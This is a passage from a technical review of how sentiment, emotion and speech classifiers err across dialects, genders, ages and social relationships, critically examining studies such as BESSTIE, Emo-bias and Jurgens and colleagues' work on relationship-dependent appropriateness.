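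GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B both kept the same label for 79% of tweets, Phi-3-Medium for 78% and Claude 3 Haiku for 72%. All four are smaller models from 2024, and current models may be more consistent.

Hassan and colleagues nevertheless describe Claude 3 Haiku as the least biased model and Llama as the most biased. They base this mainly on how many AAE tweets each model labelled negative, which was 3,101 for Llama and 2,222 for Claude. That count doesn't separate bias against AAE from a general tendency to give negative labels. A better test is whether translating the tweets into SAE moves more of them out of the negative category than into it. Llama labelled 601 tweets negative in AAE but not in SAE. About 1,050 tweets changed label in total, so at most about 450 became negative. Llama therefore gave negative labels to more of the AAE versions than the SAE versions, although the difference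 could be fairly small.

The DGI also lacks a baseline, because Hassan and colleagues don't report how often a model changes its label when someone rewords a tweet within SAE. Rewording a sentence can change a model's output even within one dialect, as Seshadri and colleagues found with templates. If rewording within SAE changed the label for 15% of tweets, dialect could account for only part of a 21% change.

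GPT-4o-mini then translated the SAE versions back into AAE. Of the tweets that Llama had originally labelled neutral, it labelled 94 negative in SAE and 742 negative after they were translated back. The increase may not reflect how Llama treats real AAE, because the text was now a language model's imitation of the dialect. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, advise against using language models for such translations because earlier research found that the models exaggerate dialect features.

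### What else changes in translation

Human translators can also change more than the dialect. Harvey and colleagues examined a widely used set of paired tweets, also drawn from the Twitter corpus. Paid online workers, who were not trained linguists, had translated about 2,000 AAE tweets into SAE. They were instructed to correct the punctuation, remove emoticons and replace abbreviations such as "lol" with full phrases. The SAE versions were therefore also more formal.

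The workers also made changes they weren't asked to make. The instructions said to keep swear words other than the n-word, but in over 10% of pairs the original contained more swear words than the translation. Some workers removed contractions or rewrote whole phrases. One tweet about men and pain contains "die real slow", and its SAE version replaces the hostile part with "What do you think?" A classifier that finds more anger in the original is correct, but a paired test would count the difference as dialect bias.

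Sentiment analysis is especially sensitive to such changes. Removing emoticons or correcting capital letters can change a VADER score even if the dialect stays the same. GPT-4o-mini's translations have similar problems, such as turning "don't be such a bitch" (in the tweet's own spelling) into "don't be so difficult" and putting "LOVE" and "HATE" into lower case. The tweet about irritating people starts by thanking God for another morning, so it contains both gratitude and annoyance. Either label is defensible, and a small change of wording may be enough to change which one a classifier chooses.

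Harvey and colleagues would prefer that speakers of each dialect write the test text, but this is slow and expensive. They recommend instead Multi-VALUE, a program that uses fixed rules to add a dialect's grammatical features to SAE text. The rules come from an atlas in which linguists recorded 235 features across 51 varieties of English. Since the program doesn't change the rest of the text, tone and swearing stay the same.

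Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) object in *BESSTIE* that grammatical rules leave out the spelling, vocabulary and ways of getting a point across that also belong to a variety of English. This makes rule-made pairs less realistic. They are good for testing whether grammar alone affects a classifier, but less useful for estimating how often it misreads real messages.

### Grammar and word choice

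If a classifier reacts mainly to a few words, such as swear words that friends use affectionately, developers could correct how it handles those words. If it misreads the dialect's grammar, they would have to train it on the dialect. Most research on this question concerns hate speech and abuse rather than sentiment, but the same issue arises in both.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets and then ran them on the Twitter corpus. All of them flagged AAE tweets as hateful or abusive more often than SAE tweets. Among tweets that contained the same suspicious keyword, the gap usually shrank but did not disappear. Keywords explain part of the gap, and grammar, spelling, topic and other words could contribute to the rest.

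Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, claimed, among other things, that swear words affect how hate speech classifiers treat AAE text. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated that part of the work and broadly confirmed the claim, but the size of the effect depended on how they replaced the swear words. Any estimate of how much of the bias comes from swearing therefore depends partly on the substitutes researchers choose.

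When Resende and colleagues repeated their analysis without the texts that contained swear words, the results did not change significantly. This differs from the previous finding but is compatible with it, because swearing can strongly affect the texts that contain it without explaining the differences among those that don't. Their test also covered sentiment tools, which swear words may affect less than they affect hate speech classifiers.

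There is also evidence that grammar matters. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) tested three small language models on GLUE, a group of language tasks that includes sentiment classification, and on a version of GLUE converted to AAE by rules. The models scored about 10 to 12 points lower on the AAE version. These scores combine all the tasks, so the drop for sentiment alone could be larger or smaller. But they show that a model can do worse on AAE even when the topic stays the same and there is no extra swearing.

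### Labels for each variety of English

Srirag and colleagues built a labelled benchmark for Australian, Indian and British English. They collected Google reviews of places in each country and comments from Reddit forums about the country. They left out tourist attractions to avoid reviews by visitors, and kept only reviews with two or four stars because one-star and five-star reviews were too easy for a small classifier. A native speaker of each variety then labelled the texts as positive or negative and as sarcastic or not.

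The researchers fine-tuned nine language models on each variety and tested them on other texts in the same variety. The table shows the average F1 score. The sentiment scores give equal weight to the positive and negative classes, even if one is much rarer, and the sarcasm scores do the same for the sarcastic and non-sarcastic classes.

| Task | Australian | British | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
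| Sentiment, Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Sarcasm, Reddit comments | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

This is an error gap, and for sentiment, the amount of training data and the share of positive texts do not easily explain it. The models had more Indian reviews than Australian ones to learn from (1,648 against 946), and the share of positive reviews was about the same in all three countries. Only 12% of the British Reddit comments were positive, which should make them the hardest to classify, yet the models did better on them than on the Indian comments.

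The exact size of the gap is less certain. One of the nine models, Qwen, averaged only 0.45 on the reviews, about the score it would get by labelling every review positive. Its fine-tuning seems to have failed for at least some varieties. One such failure can lower a variety's average by about 0.1 at most, so it can't explain the whole gap of 0.30 between Australian and Indian reviews. The Indian texts were also shorter, and some of the Reddit comments mixed English with another language, so a classifier may struggle with the mixing rather than with Indian English itself.

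The differences for sarcasm are small and may partly reflect how common sarcasm was in each variety. The annotators marked 42% of the Australian comments as sarcastic, 22% of the British and 13% of the Indian. Precision, and therefore F1, tends to be lower when a class is rare. The sarcasm labels are also less reliable than the sentiment labels. When a second native speaker relabelled 50 texts per variety, agreement beyond chance was between 0.61 and 0.79 for sentiment and between 0.47 and 0.63 for sarcasm, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

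The researchers examined texts that Mistral, the best model overall, misclassified. They counted 97 features of Indian English in 90 Indian texts, compared with 9 features of Australian English in 70 Australian texts. Local expressions were common in all three groups. These counts suggest that dialect features cause errors, but they cover only misclassified texts. If the texts that Mistral classified correctly contain just as many features, the features may not be causing the errors.

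BESSTIE's labels come from readers who speak the same variety of English as the writer, but they still record what a reader perceived. The benchmark does not include AAE. Dorn and colleagues recruited AAE speakers to annotate text in that dialect.

### Arabic and German dialects

Dialect gaps also occur in Arabic. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, 2026) compared two dialects of Egyptian Arabic: the prestigious dialect of Cairo and Sa'idi, which many Egyptians associate with rural and uneducated speakers. The researchers rewrote Sa'idi sentences, usually changing a single feature to its Cairene form, and checked which version five language models assigned a higher probability. Four of the models assigned a higher probability to the Cairene version about 80% of the time, and the fifth did so about half the time.

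As a control, the study also added a third version to each pair, with a meaningless form in place of the dialect feature. Most models ranked this version first only about 2% of the time. When the Cairene version came first, the Sa'idi one ranked above the meaningless one in around 90% of cases. The models therefore treated Sa'idi as Arabic rather than as a string of errors, but still gave it a lower probability than Cairene. Translated-pair tests of sentiment could use the same kind of control to separate a reaction to dialect from a reaction to any unfamiliar text.

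A model can assign a low probability to a sentence and still label its emotion correctly. Eida and colleagues did find that the models tended to do worse on general knowledge questions with Sa'idi features than on those with Cairene ones, though this varied by model. Srirag and colleagues mention ArSarcasm-v2, a collection of Arabic tweets labelled for sentiment, sarcasm and dialect, which researchers could use to test sentiment directly.

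According to Eida and colleagues, a 2025 study by Bui and others found that language models associate German dialects such as Bavarian with more negative adjectives than standard German. These adjectives describe the people who speak the dialect rather than the emotion in a text.

### Judgements about the speaker

A model can misread a message as angry, or it can read the message correctly and still attribute an unflattering trait, such as aggressiveness, to its author. For example, a model might label an AAE tweet as joyful, in agreement with its author, and still rate the author as less intelligent than someone who expressed the same joy in SAE. Sentiment tests would not detect this bias because they check how a model labels the message rather than how it judges the writer.

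Researchers study such judgements with matched guise probing, which adapts an older experiment in which people rated recordings of different dialects. The model sees the same message in two dialects and rates the message or its author. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three models rated paired tweets on 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. On average, the SAE versions scored higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones. The gap was generally larger when the models saw both versions together, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. This is relevant to hiring, where a program may rank applicants against one another.

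In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested ten models on adjectives that matter in housing, such as "reliable" and "risky". All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English. Standard Nigerian English, which has more prestige than Pidgin, did better than Standard American English when the context was choosing a tenant, but worse as the relationship became closer. Race alone doesn't explain this pattern, since Nigerians speak both Pidgin and Standard Nigerian English.

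Both studies used the paired tweets that Harvey and colleagues criticised. If the AAE version contains a swear word and the SAE version doesn't, a higher rating for rudeness may be fair. A lower rating for intelligence is harder to justify this way, but the difference in formality could still contribute to it. In the housing study, a language model wrote the Nigerian versions, although two native speakers checked them.

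### What training and translation have repaired

Blodgett and colleagues removed the disparity in recognising tweets as English by combining an existing language identifier with their own model of AAE. This keeps AAE tweets in the analysis, but it doesn't help a sentiment classifier interpret them.

The next attempts came from hate speech research. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training, which trains a classifier to detect abuse while discouraging it from relying on signs of AAE. This substantially reduced false positives on AAE text with little loss of overall performance. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) combined classifiers instead, and also reported a substantial reduction in bias with little loss of performance.

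Neither method necessarily works for emotion. Treating AAE as a distraction makes sense if a classifier falsely links the dialect to abuse, but the dialect's grammar and vocabulary also carry meaning. A classifier that ignores them may miss part of what the writer expressed. It could wrongly label fewer texts as angry but also miss more of the real anger.

Another approach is to train a model on the dialect. When Srirag and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on one variety of English, it improved on that variety. It remained about as good at classifying sentiment in the other two, but became worse at detecting sarcasm in them. A company that served all three countries could probably use one sentiment classifier but might need three for sarcasm.

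Painter and colleagues trained three language models on about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) from 18 varieties of English, then fine-tuned them to follow instructions. The table shows the models' scores on BESSTIE, in per cent, before this training and after the fine-tuning.

| Model | Sentiment before | Sentiment after | Sarcasm before | Sarcasm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.1 | 90.2 | 37.5 | 41.5 |
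| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.1 | 84.7 | 38.3 | 38.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 85.2 | 82.5 | 34.4 | 25.8 |

Only Qwen clearly improved. Its score on the AAE version of GLUE also rose, from 56.1 to 65.6, while its score on the standard version fell from 68.4 to 64.0. The gap between the two disappeared partly because the model got worse at standard English. Llama barely improved on the AAE version, and Gemma got worse. The training text may be partly to blame, since it was mostly formal or semi-formal, including legal proceedings and scripted broadcasts, whereas Reddit comments are informal.

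The BESSTIE scores in this comparison are for the whole benchmark, so they do not show whether Qwen's errors on Indian English fell to the level of its errors on Australian English. A classifier can improve on average while the gap between groups stays the same or grows, so evaluating a remedy for bias requires separate results for each group.

Biased trait judgements have been no easier to fix. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to give each AAE tweet the ratings it had given the SAE version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap between the two versions' ratings shrank for about half of the traits but grew for others. The results were also mixed when it compared tweets side by side. Prompting the models to be fair sometimes worked better than fine-tuning but was less reliable.

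More training on AAE would require more suitable text. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) reports that the dialect is still underrepresented in the data used to train and fine-tune language models. An organisation without such data could translate messages into SAE before scoring them. Hassan and colleagues' results show that this would change many labels, but they don't show whether the new labels would be more accurate, because there were no human labels for comparison. A translator that softens insults and removes emphasis could also make an angry message look calm.

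## Testing emotion recognition from the voice

A speech emotion model scores a recording, so it can pick up anger in a raised voice even when the words are neutral. It can also make mistakes that no test on text would detect, such as treating the usual pitch of one group's voices as a sign of excitement. Most audits of these models compare men and women, and far fewer cover race, age or accent.

### From sound to label

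Older models start from a fixed set of acoustic measurements, such as pitch and loudness. Gómez-Zaragozá, del Amor and colleagues (2024), in *EMOVOME*, used 88 of them as a baseline, and models built on pre-trained speech networks did about 10 points better. Such networks, including WavLM and HuBERT, have already learned from large amounts of unlabelled speech. A typical model works like this:

1. The network turns the recording into a long series of vectors (lists of numbers), each describing a fraction of a second.
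2. The model pools these over time, so that every recording becomes a single vector whatever its length.
3. A small classifier turns the vector into a share for each emotion, and the shares add up to 1.
4. An emotion counts as present if its share is higher than 1 divided by the number of emotions. With eight emotions, the cut-off is 0.125.

The classifier learns from listeners' votes. If six of ten listeners hear anger in a clip and four hear sadness, the label is 0.6 anger and 0.4 sadness. Some models instead estimate valence (how positive the emotion is) and arousal (how strong it is).

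### Actors and listeners

Many audits use CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 clips in which 91 actors deliver 12 sentences in six emotions. At least seven people rated each clip. The actors may not feel the emotions they perform, so the labels can't be checked against felt emotion. The ratings record the emotions listeners perceived, so a model that repeats the listeners' mistakes will look accurate, as it would with text.

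Acted emotion is also easier to recognise. Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues collected 999 real WhatsApp voice messages from 100 Spanish speakers. Their best model averaged 43% accuracy across four emotions in these messages, compared with 75% across eight emotions in RAVDESS, a set of recordings by 24 actors. Random guessing would score 25% on the messages and 12.5% on RAVDESS. Acting may not explain the whole difference, because the RAVDESS actors repeat two fixed sentences, while the messages vary in wording, length and background noise.

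Three untrained raters and two psychologists labelled the messages. They agreed fairly well on valence (0.61 to 0.75 between pairs of raters, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but poorly on arousal (0.08 to 0.41). The gender gap in accuracy depended on whose ratings the researchers used. Models trained and tested on the psychologists' labels were about 10 points more accurate for men on both scales. With the untrained raters' labels, the models were 4.6 points more accurate for men on valence and 1.9 points more accurate for women on arousal. Combining all the ratings reduced the gaps to 0.3 and 1.4 points.

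The test covered only 20 speakers, so chance could account for some of this. On RAVDESS, with five test speakers, the same team found a gap of 29.7 points in favour of women and drew no conclusion from it.

### Gender gaps in 96 models

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Emo-bias*. They paired each of 15 pre-trained networks and one simple acoustic baseline with each of six datasets, which gave 96 models. Four of the datasets contain acted speech and two contain podcasts; four are in English and two in Mandarin.

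Overall, the models did slightly better on women's voices. Their average F1 score was about 2.5 points higher for women on CREMA-D, but on MSP-Podcast, a collection of English podcast clips, the scores for women and men mostly differed by about a point or less.

Gaps for single emotions were much larger. On the Mandarin podcasts, F1 for neutral speech was about 25 points higher for men, and F1 for happiness was about 29 points higher for women. These gaps largely cancel out in an overall score. They appeared with every pre-trained network tested, while the English podcasts showed only small gaps for the same two emotions. The dataset therefore seems to affect the gaps more than the network does.

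Lin and colleagues trace the gaps to uneven labels in the training data. For each emotion, they subtracted its average share in men's labels from its average share in women's, then correlated this difference with the F1 gap. The correlation was often above 0.6 on the acted datasets and between 0.22 and 0.62 on the podcasts.

These correlations rest on very few points. The highest, 1.00 on the MSP-IMPROV dataset, covers four emotions. Part of the correlation may also come from how F1 is calculated. If the women in a dataset sound happy more often than the men, the model's F1 for happiness will tend to be higher for women even if its error rates are the same for both genders.

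*EMO-Debias* (Lin, Chou and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence from an experiment that changed the mix of men and women within each emotion in the training data and left the test data alone. In one version of MSP-Podcast, the model was trained to recognize happiness on 7,142 clips of men and 357 of women. As the mix went from 1:1 to 1:40, the gap between men and women in the true positive rate (the share of clips with an emotion in which the model detects it) rose from 0.08 to 0.21 on MSP-Podcast and from 0.10 to 0.31 on CREMA-D. Overall accuracy fell by only two or three points. Some of the gap remained with balanced data, so uneven numbers are not the only cause.

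### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Audits of speech models often use two definitions of fairness. A model meets demographic parity if it gives each label at the same rate to both groups. It meets equalised odds if both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

In the invented example of Groups A and B near the start, the classifier flagged 12% of Group A's texts as angry and 28% of Group B's, a demographic parity gap of 16 percentage points. It also failed equalised odds, because its true and false positive rates were both higher for Group B.

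A model can meet one definition of fairness and fail the other. If a larger share of one group's recordings express happiness, a model that labels every recording correctly violates demographic parity. *EMO-Debias* reports the opposite case, in which adversarial training to suppress signs of the speaker's gender cut the demographic parity gap on MSP-Podcast from 0.12 to 0.03 but raised the gap in true positive rates from 0.19 to 0.52. Giving more weight to clips from the scarcer gender instead reduced the true positive gap to 0.08, although F1 fell from 0.43 to 0.37.

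### Does fairness carry over to another dataset?

Upadhyay, Chien and Lee (2025), in *Is It Still Fair?*, tested whether a model that is fair on one dataset stays fair on another. They trained emotion recognition models on labelled English clips from MSP-Podcast and tested them on BIIC-Podcast, a similar collection in Taiwanese Mandarin. They used separate yes-or-no classifiers for neutral speech, happiness, anger and sadness.

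The researchers took a model designed to transfer between languages and reweighted its English training data to make the model fairer. The table shows the gaps in their first set of results, averaged over the four emotions, where zero would be perfectly fair.

| | English, before | English, after | Mandarin, before | Mandarin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
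| Equalised odds gap | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the improvement did not carry over to Mandarin, but their figures suggest that it partly did. The demographic parity gap in Mandarin fell by about a third. The equalised odds gap fell much less, and both gaps remained about twice as large as in English.

The reweighted model was also poor at recognising anger in Mandarin. Its recall, averaged over angry and other clips, was 50% for men, no better than guessing, and 58% for women. In a second table, the same method has a recall of 53% for men and 45% for women, so it isn't clear which gender the method disadvantages.

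The team's own remedy discourages the model from using gender in either language and draws English and Mandarin voices of the same gender closer together in its internal representation. In the second table, this reduced the average equalised odds gap in Mandarin from 0.42 to 0.24. Recall was 1 to 2.5 points lower than with the original transfer model. The method requires gender labels for the Mandarin speakers in the training data, so a company couldn't apply it using English data alone.

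### Separating sex, age, race and ethnicity

Comparing two groups at a time can mislead. If the older speakers in a dataset are mostly men, an apparent gender gap may really be an age gap. Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, tried to separate such effects in HuBERT and WavLM models trained on CREMA-D.

For each clip and emotion, the error is −log(p) if the emotion is the correct label and −log(1 − p) if it isn't, where p is the probability the model gave to that emotion. A happy clip with p = 0.5 for happiness has an error of 0.69, and one with p = 0.1 has an error of 2.30, so confident mistakes count for more. A second, small model learned to predict this error from the speaker's demographics and 100 features of the recording. Its weight for each attribute estimates how much that attribute contributes to the error.

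The table shows the weights for HuBERT. A positive number means more error for men, for speakers aged 20 to 35, for white speakers or for non-Hispanic speakers. A negative number means more error for speakers outside that group.

| Emotion | Sex | Age | Race | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −0.004 | 0.041 | −0.075 | −0.005 |
| Disgust | −0.027 | 0.047 | −0.004 | −0.020 |
| Fear | 0.055 | −0.037 | −0.037 | 0.002 |
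| Happiness | 0.140 | 0.015 | −0.023 | −0.031 |
| Neutral | −0.057 | 0.071 | 0.080 | 0.017 |
| Sadness | −0.068 | 0.040 | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The largest weight is for the effect of sex on the error for happiness, which is higher for men. The same weight was even larger for WavLM (0.180). This agrees with *Emo-bias*, where F1 for happiness on CREMA-D was about 9 points higher for women. For sadness, F1 in *Emo-bias* was about 8 points higher for women, but here women's clips have more error. These results may not conflict, because F1 ignores clips in which a model correctly finds no sadness, while this error counts every clip.

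Both models had higher error on anger for speakers who weren't white and higher error on neutral speech for white speakers. Ogunnubi and colleagues consider these effects weak and give no margins of error for them. They also split the clips at random rather than by speaker, so the training data almost certainly included other clips of the test actors. Errors on unfamiliar voices could follow a different pattern. The 100 recording features may also carry information about a speaker's sex or age, in which case the weights understate how much those attributes contribute.

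The researchers checked their method on artificial data with known biases. Its scores correlated with the true pattern at 0.82, barely more strongly than a simple measure based on false positive rates (0.79, ignoring the sign). The method's main advantage is that it considers several attributes together.

### Speech language models

Newer systems take a recording and a written instruction and return an answer directly. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (Pang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on dialogue from a television series in English, Japanese and German. Voxtral-Mini's accuracy on men's and women's voices differed by 7.9 points in English and 1.4 in Japanese. For Qwen2-Audio, the difference was 1.8 points in English and 7.2 in Japanese. The paper reports only the size of each gap, not whether accuracy was higher for men or for women.

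Adding a transcript usually improved accuracy but did not reliably reduce the gap. Ultravox had the smallest overall gap without a transcript, 1.9 points, but it was right only 25% of the time, and a model that does badly for everyone can have a very small gap.

*When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) used synthetic speech to hold the words constant, much like the identity-swap tests on text. A speech generator read 120 neutral texts in 24 voices that varied by gender, age and accent, and in ten styles, such as cheerful or angry. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 recognised the style in 71.4% of clips with female voices and 65.2% of those with male voices. For Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live, the figures were 73.0% and 67.9%. Both gaps favour women, as in *Emo-bias*, but the speech generator may have made the styles clearer in its female voices.

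### Accent, dialect, race and age

For these two models, Shamsaie and Modarressi report accent and age gaps only for answering questions about what the speaker said. Those gaps don't establish that emotion recognition also varies with accent or age, because a model can misinterpret a question and still correctly identify the speaker's anger. The synthetic voices included Indian, Spanish-accented and Mandarin-accented English, so the recordings could have shown whether accent affects emotion recognition.

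Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025), in *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, tested for age bias by asking 12 Danish teenagers and 12 adults aged 55 or over to say "It is time to get ready" in four emotions, in both Danish and English. They measured how far the model's estimate was from the emotion the speaker was trying to convey, rather than from a listener's impression. They found no significant difference by age or language, but with 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate gap.

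Missing information about speakers limits larger tests. In *CO-VADA*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) used three common datasets, CREMA-D, MSP-Podcast and MSP-IMPROV, but only CREMA-D recorded race and age. They measured gaps by race and age on CREMA-D, but used models trained on data they had deliberately skewed by gender, so the results don't show how large those gaps would be under ordinary conditions.

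Dialect is the largest gap in the evidence. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) surveys over 400 studies of speech systems and identifies subjective emotion labels as a source of bias. But a search for audits comparing voice-emotion errors across dialects, such as AAE and General American English, found none. Resende and colleagues used interviews with African American speakers but scored the transcripts rather than the recordings. CREMA-D can't fill the gap because its actors all deliver the same 12 sentences, so they can't use a dialect's own grammar or vocabulary. Transcription error rates can't either, since they measure whether a system gets the words right, not whether it recognises the emotion.

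## Messages between friends, partners, family and strangers

Audits by gender, age or dialect put each person in one group, but the same person writes to people in different relationships. Someone may use the same words to mean different things to a sister, a manager and a stranger, and a classifier that receives only the text can't distinguish these uses.

Jurgens, Seth and colleagues (2023), in *Your spouse needs professional help*, give examples of messages whose meaning depends on the relationship. "You are so dumb" is likely to be a joke between siblings or best friends but would offend in many other relationships. "At least you called him by his correct name" can be encouragement from a spouse or a subtle insult from someone less supportive. "You made a mistake there" is more likely to offend if the listener has a higher status than the speaker. Swearing usually breaks a social norm,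 but research they cite found that close friends and co-workers also swear to show solidarity.

In a swap test, the score should stay the same when a researcher changes "Ebony" to "Amanda". But the correct label for a message may change when it goes to a stranger instead of a friend. If it does, a classifier that gives the same label both times is wrong at least once.

For an invented example, suppose that a dataset contains 1,000 uses of "you are so dumb".

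| | Between friends | Between strangers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Hostile uses | 20 (10%) | 640 (80%) | 660 (66%) |
| Text-only model's estimate | 66% | 66% | 66% |

A text-only model can at best learn the overall rate, 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 10% = 66%, and apply it to everyone. This estimate is correct on average but too low for strangers and far too high for friends. A program that flags every message with an estimate above 50% would flag all 1,000, including 180 harmless messages between friends and 160 between strangers, for 340 errors in all. A program that was also given the relationship would flag only the strangers' messages. It would still make 180 errors, wrongly flagging 160 harmless messages between strangers and missing 20 harmful ones between friends.

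The text-only program flags everything, so its false positive rate is 100% for both groups. The difference between them shows up in precision, since 80% of the flags are correct for strangers and only 10% for friends.

The mix of relationships in the training data affects whose messages are misclassified. If 80% of the uses came from friends, the model's estimate would be 24% and the program would flag nothing. It would correctly ignore teasing between friends but miss every hostile message between strangers. Many emotion datasets come from public tweets and Reddit comments, which probably contain far more exchanges between strangers than private messages do.

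### Judging whether a message is appropriate

Jurgens and colleagues tested whether a model can use the relationship between speaker and listener when given it. They listed 49 relationship types, from best friends and siblings to landlords and rivals, and treated a boss writing to an employee separately from an employee writing to a boss. Annotators first decided whether a message was plausible in a given relationship. If it was, they judged whether the listener would feel offended or uncomfortable. This produced 12,236 judgements of 5,299 messages, of which 38% were "inappropriate".

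Only five people, all authors of the study, supplied these judgements. When two of them rated the same messages separately, their agreement beyond chance on appropriateness was 0.46. It rose to 0.92 after they discussed what the messages meant and revised their ratings. Much of their disagreement was about what a message meant rather than what people in a given relationship may say to each other.

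The researchers then trained several language models on the judgements. They gave the best one, Flan-T5-XL, a description of the relationship and the text of the message, and asked whether the message was inappropriate. The model's F1 score was 0.70. Google's Perspective, which scored the toxicity of the text alone, reached 0.157, below the 0.40 for random guessing.

That comparison exaggerates the value of knowing the relationship. The researchers counted a message as toxic only if Perspective scored it above 0.7, and at that cut-off the tool found fewer than 10% of the inappropriate messages. They had also told annotators to skip messages that would offend in any relationship, which are the ones a toxicity tool detects best. A fairer baseline would be Flan-T5-XL trained on the same messages without the relationship, but the study doesn't include that test.

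The trained model's performance also varied greatly between relationships. In the table, recall is the share of inappropriate messages that the model found.

| Speaker and listener | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Best friends | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Married couple | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Parent to child | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Strangers | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
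| Boss to employee | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The model missed 86% of the messages between friends that annotators considered inappropriate, and 88% of its flags in this group were wrong. Inappropriate messages were rare between friends. Rarity in the test data tends to lower precision and F1, but it doesn't affect recall, which was also very low. The model may have learned from its training examples that almost anything is acceptable between friends. The exact figures are uncertain because the test set averaged only about 41 judgements per relationship.

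The model also had trouble with kinds of relationship that were missing from its training data. When the researchers removed all family relationships, it did poorly on them, even though the remaining data included other unequal relationships, such as teacher and student. A developer would therefore need training examples of each kind of relationship.

To estimate how much ordinary conversation depends on the relationship, Jurgens and colleagues used the model to classify 47,801 lines of film dialogue as appropriate or inappropriate, both in their original relationship and in others. About 19% of the lines classified as appropriate in their original relationship were classified as inappropriate in some other one. No human checked these labels, and the model tended to label too many messages inappropriate, so the true share may be lower. Film characters may also talk differently from people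 who text each other.

Judging whether a message is appropriate is different from identifying its emotion. The annotators thought "She is actually so attractive" was fine between friends but inappropriate from a student to a teacher, yet it is a positive remark in both cases. They accepted "Sorry, were we 2-0 against you? I forget" between rivals, although it is a taunt. A furious message to a partner can also be appropriate. A model could therefore judge appropriateness well and still get the emotion wrong. The study gives good reason to expect that emotion labels also depend on the relationship, but it doesn't measure how much.

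### Authors, outsiders and recipients

The people who label messages for training are usually strangers to both the sender and the recipient. Kim, Razi and colleagues studied how much this matters for bullying in *You Don't Know How I Feel* (2021). They used posts from TalkLife, a peer-support app whose users are mostly aged 15 to 24 and must file each post under one of more than thirty categories. The researchers took 1,200 posts that users had filed under "Bullying" and 800 filed under mental health, family, friends or relationships. They left out posts containing the word "bully" because it would have made the task too easy.

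Five students then sorted the same 2,000 posts into the five categories. After discussing the difficult cases, they labeled 535 as bullying, fewer than half as many as the authors had.

Part of this gap comes from the task, because each post could have only one category, and a post about a cruel parent fits both "Bullying" and "Family". The students also agreed to reject a post if they weren't sure. An author's choice from a menu is also only a rough guide to how they see what happened.

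The researchers next trained one set of classifiers on the authors' labels and another on the students' labels, and tested both on new posts. Half of the test posts came from the bullying category. The table shows the results for the logistic regression classifiers, averaged over two training sets.

| | Trained on authors' labels | Trained on students' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying posts found | 72% | 29% |
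| Other posts wrongly flagged | 49% | 9% |
| Precision | 61% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 61% | 60% |

The two classifiers were almost equally accurate but made opposite kinds of error. The first would suit a support service that wants to reach every victim, although it also flags half of the other posts. A platform that bans people for bullying would prefer the second because it wrongly flags fewer posts.

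The test favours the classifier trained on authors' labels, because authors also supplied the correct answers. Some of the difference may also reflect how readily each classifier predicts bullying rather than how well it recognises it. In one of the two training sets, authors labelled half of the posts as bullying but the students labelled at most a third, so training on the students' labels favoured the answer "no". A lower cut-off might have narrowed the gap.

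The classifiers also seem to have learned different ideas of bullying. The best model trained on students' labels gave anger words a weight of 0.56, while the best one trained on authors' labels gave them 0.32. The model trained on students' labels missed a post that condemned touching people because of their clothes, which its author had filed under bullying. The post didn't describe any incident, so an outsider had to guess that the author was writing from experience. Kim and colleagues did not separate the results by who had done the bullying, so their study shows a gap between authors and outsiders, but not whether the gap is larger when the bully is a friend or relative.

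Recipients know much more than outside annotators. *I get u* (Pollmann and Roos, 2025) describes an earlier study in which people supplied work emails they had found negative. Outside readers rated the emails less negative than the recipients did (4.5 versus 5.1 on a seven-point scale). One email told all staff to work at least two Sundays a month. It contained no hostile words, but its recipient went to church on Sundays.

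Pollmann and Roos studied how well recipients understand the sender. They asked people to find a text conversation in which a friend had replied to their suggestion to do something together. The recipient rated how positive the reply had seemed, from 1 to 9, and the friend rated how positive it was meant to be. In 171 pairs, the average was 7.25 for recipients and 7.39 for senders. In a second study, of 61 work or school emails, the average was 7.07 for recipients and 6.92 for senders. In both studies, the researchers could rule out an average difference of more than half a point.

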